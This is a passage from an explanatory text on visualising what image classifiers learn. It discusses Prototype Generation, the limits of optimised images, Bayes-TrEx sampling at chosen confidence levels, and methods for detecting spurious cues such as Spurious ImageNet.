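Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, try to make images that pass this check. They define a prototype as an input that maximises the class's logit while keeping the network's internal activations close to those of natural images. To measure closeness, they average the activations of many photographs of the class at every layer and set two conditions:

- The sum over all layers of the absolute differences between the prototype's activations and these averages is no larger than for any single photograph of the class.
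- At every layer, the prototype's activations agree with the average in rank order at least as well as any single photograph's do.

Tagade and Rumbelow's procedure starts from a random image and first adjusts it until every class has about the same probability. It then raises the target class's logit by changing pixels directly, with a smoothness penalty and random transformations. They avoid optimising waves because they found that doing so made the images less representative.

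The test used 11 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with 100 photographs of each. In 55 of ResNet-18's 67 layers and 150 of GoogLeNet's 223, the prototypes were closer to the class average than the photographs were. The table gives the average rank correlation with the class average.

| Image | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
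| Photograph of another class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The two conditions require a prototype to beat every photograph, but Tagade and Rumbelow compare it only with the average over photographs, so their results don't show that the prototype meets them. They also chose the random transformations by trying 125 settings on the goldfish class and keeping the one with the highest rank correlation, the same measure they report in their results. Goldfish wasn't one of the 11 test classes, but this tuning still gave their method an advantage over Olah and co-authors' method, which they hadn't tuned in this way.

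The conditions also don't select typical images. A prototype that does better than every photograph on this measure is a composite of the class, like the animal with the common version of all 100 traits. It can be a useful summary of the class, but it isn't an ordinary member.

### What the highest and lowest responses leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit that applies no matter how natural the images look. Suppose someone knows only that a crest gives the highest confidence in A, 0.99, and that spots give the lowest, 0.33. The confidence for stripes could be anywhere in between. Guessing the midpoint, 0.66, keeps the error to at most 0.33, which is half the range. No rule can guarantee a smaller error from the two extremes alone, even if the person knows that the function is a trained neural network.

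Even a weighted sum of two pixels has this problem. If pixels a and b each lie between 0 and 1, the functions 0.9a + 0.1b and 0.1a + 0.9b are both highest when the two pixels are 1 and lowest when they are 0, so their optimised images are identical. But when a = 1 and b = 0, the first function gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. The optimised images therefore don't show whether a new image will get a high or a low response.

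Knowing more about the function can help. For instance, if its output changes only slowly with its input, inputs near the maximum must also produce high outputs. But for ordinary networks, this kind of guarantee is usually too weak to be useful.

The theorem is about the worst case, and real networks are often more predictable. In the first experiment of Borowski and colleagues, participants answered correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images, probably because similar images often get similar responses. But the theorem does rule out treating an optimised image as proof of how a network behaves on other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using such images to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always alongside other methods, such as looking at real dataset images.

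### Real photographs from the whole range of confidence

The photographs in these experiments were also extremes, because the experimenters picked those with the strongest activations. Choosing the photographs that a classifier labels with the highest confidence has the same drawback. Out of 1,000 photographs of species A, the top nine would show only crested animals and give a false impression of the species.

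Choosing photographs from several levels of confidence helps people understand the classifier better. A page with crested animals at 0.99, striped ones at 0.75 and spotted ones at 0.33 shows which markings are strong evidence for A, which are weaker evidence and which are evidence against it. Showing only the two extremes would leave out the value for striped animals. Equal numbers from each level would hide how common each marking is, so the page should also give the share of photographs at each level (1%, 60% and 39%).

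The experiments support this only indirectly. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' study tended to do better when they saw weakly as well as strongly activating images, so contrast helps. When Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating photographs with middle-ranked ones as a control, the replacements were nearly useless, so images from the middle of the range probably need the extremes beside them. Neither Borowski and colleagues nor Zimmermann and colleagues tried reference images from the middle. A fair test would also ask people about new photographs from the whole range, since testing only on extreme photographs favours extreme references.

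Real photographs aren't always available. *ProDG* (2026) points out that most methods for finding prototypes need to search a dataset, which privacy rules can forbid in healthcare. *ProDG* generates the prototypes from the trained network instead. A dataset can also lack examples of the behaviour someone wants to see, such as confident mistakes.

### Sampling at a chosen confidence

Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Bayes-TrEx*, generate realistic inputs at whatever confidence the user chooses. Call the target confidence t. Ideally, the method would draw from p(x) and keep only inputs with p(c|x) exactly equal to t. But such inputs can be so rare that a search would practically never land on one, and an exact condition gives no hint about which way to move. Booth and colleagues therefore relax it and sample from

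q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(−(p(c|x) − t)² / (2σ²))

The exponential factor is 1 when the confidence matches the target and shrinks as the difference between them grows. They use σ = 0.05, so the factor is 0.61 when the confidence misses the target by 0.05 and 0.0003 when it misses by 0.20. A smaller σ gives closer matches but makes sampling harder.

For the two species, this returns almost only striped animals at t = 0.75 and almost only crested ones at t = 1. The factor p(x) makes common inputs more likely among those with the right confidence, and should keep out fooling images. But if all the inputs with the highest confidence are unusual, p(x) can't make them typical.

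To sample from q, Booth and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which takes a random walk that visits each input in proportion to its probability. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Start with a code that a generator can turn into an image, or with a description of a scene that a program can draw.
2. Make a small random change to the code or description.
3. Produce the new image, run the classifier on it, and multiply the exponential factor by the probability of the new code.
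4. If this product is higher than before, accept the change. If it is lower, accept the change with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one.
5. Repeat, recording the current image each time, including when the change was rejected.

They used this version for CLEVR, which consists of computer-drawn scenes of cubes, cylinders and spheres. For handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients. The classifier's confidences were mostly close to the targets. When they asked for digits halfway between 1 and 7, the average confidence was 0.49 for each class.

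The method can also search for confident mistakes. If p(x) contains no members of the target class, every input the classifier confidently assigns to that class is an error. In one CLEVR scene with only cylinders and cubes, the classifier was 97.1% confident that there was exactly one sphere. A saliency map, which marks the pixels that matter most to the output, highlighted a small red cylinder. When Booth and colleagues removed the cylinder, confidence fell to 0.1%, so the classifier had evidently mistaken it for a sphere.

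They also searched the ordinary test sets for confident mistakes and ambiguous images. They found few, and most of those came from wrong labels rather than errors by the classifier. Sampling produced many more, but it doesn't show how often such errors occur in practice. Because it targets them, it could return a thousand examples of a one-in-a-million failure.

Failed searches are harder to interpret. Booth and colleagues found no digit that was equally likely to be a 0 or a 7, which is plausible because the two look so different. But they also rarely found any ambiguous images with their sharper generator, and they suggest that this generator may have made the random walk inefficient. So a search can fail because the sampler got stuck, even if such an image exists. The generator also limits how realistic the images can be.

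### Finding an irrelevant cue

Generated images can be most useful for suggesting that a classifier relies on something it shouldn't. In an example from Tagade and Rumbelow, ResNet-18's prototype for "academic gown" contained a prominent face, while its prototype for "mortarboard", the flat cap that graduates wear, had only a faint one. They guessed that a face would lead the network to mistake a mortarboard for a gown, and tested this on real photographs that contained no gowns.

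| Photographs | Correctly classified | Average confidence in "mortarboard" | Average confidence in "academic gown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortarboard without a face | 92.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Mortarboard with a face | 70.5% | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The prediction was correct, but photographs of a cap on someone's head differ from photographs of a cap alone in more ways than the presence of a face. Editing the face out of the same photographs would be a stricter test.

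The face in the gown prototype was also light-skinned, so Tagade and Rumbelow predicted that the network would recognise gowns better on lighter-skinned people. Accuracy was 72.5% for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people. With about 50 photographs in each group, a difference this large could easily be due to chance, so the result is only a reason to collect more data.

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked across ImageNet for cues that a network uses but that don't belong to the class. To find them, they split the network's features into components and visualised the components. They then checked whether the cue alone was enough to make a classifier predict the class. By this standard, grass would be a harmful cue for "lawn mower" if a classifier labelled photographs of an empty lawn as lawn mowers.

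This check works even if the generated image that suggested the cue was unrealistic, so it avoids the main doubt about such images. Neuhaus and colleagues collected the test photographs in a dataset called Spurious ImageNet, which others can use to measure how much any ImageNet classifier depends on these cues. They also offer a correction called SpuFix, which reduces this dependence without new labels or retraining.

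A check of this kind can only confirm cues that someone already suspects. To measure how many cues a visualisation method misses, researchers can plant some in a network and see whether people find them. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) did this with 100 people, who looked at visualisations and picked the planted cue from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. One entry was Prototype Generation, which may be hard to use for this purpose at scale, according to the competition report. If a network has learned many natural features for a class, the generated images may show those and omit the planted cue, unless someone generates many images at once and carefully tunes how strongly they must differ.
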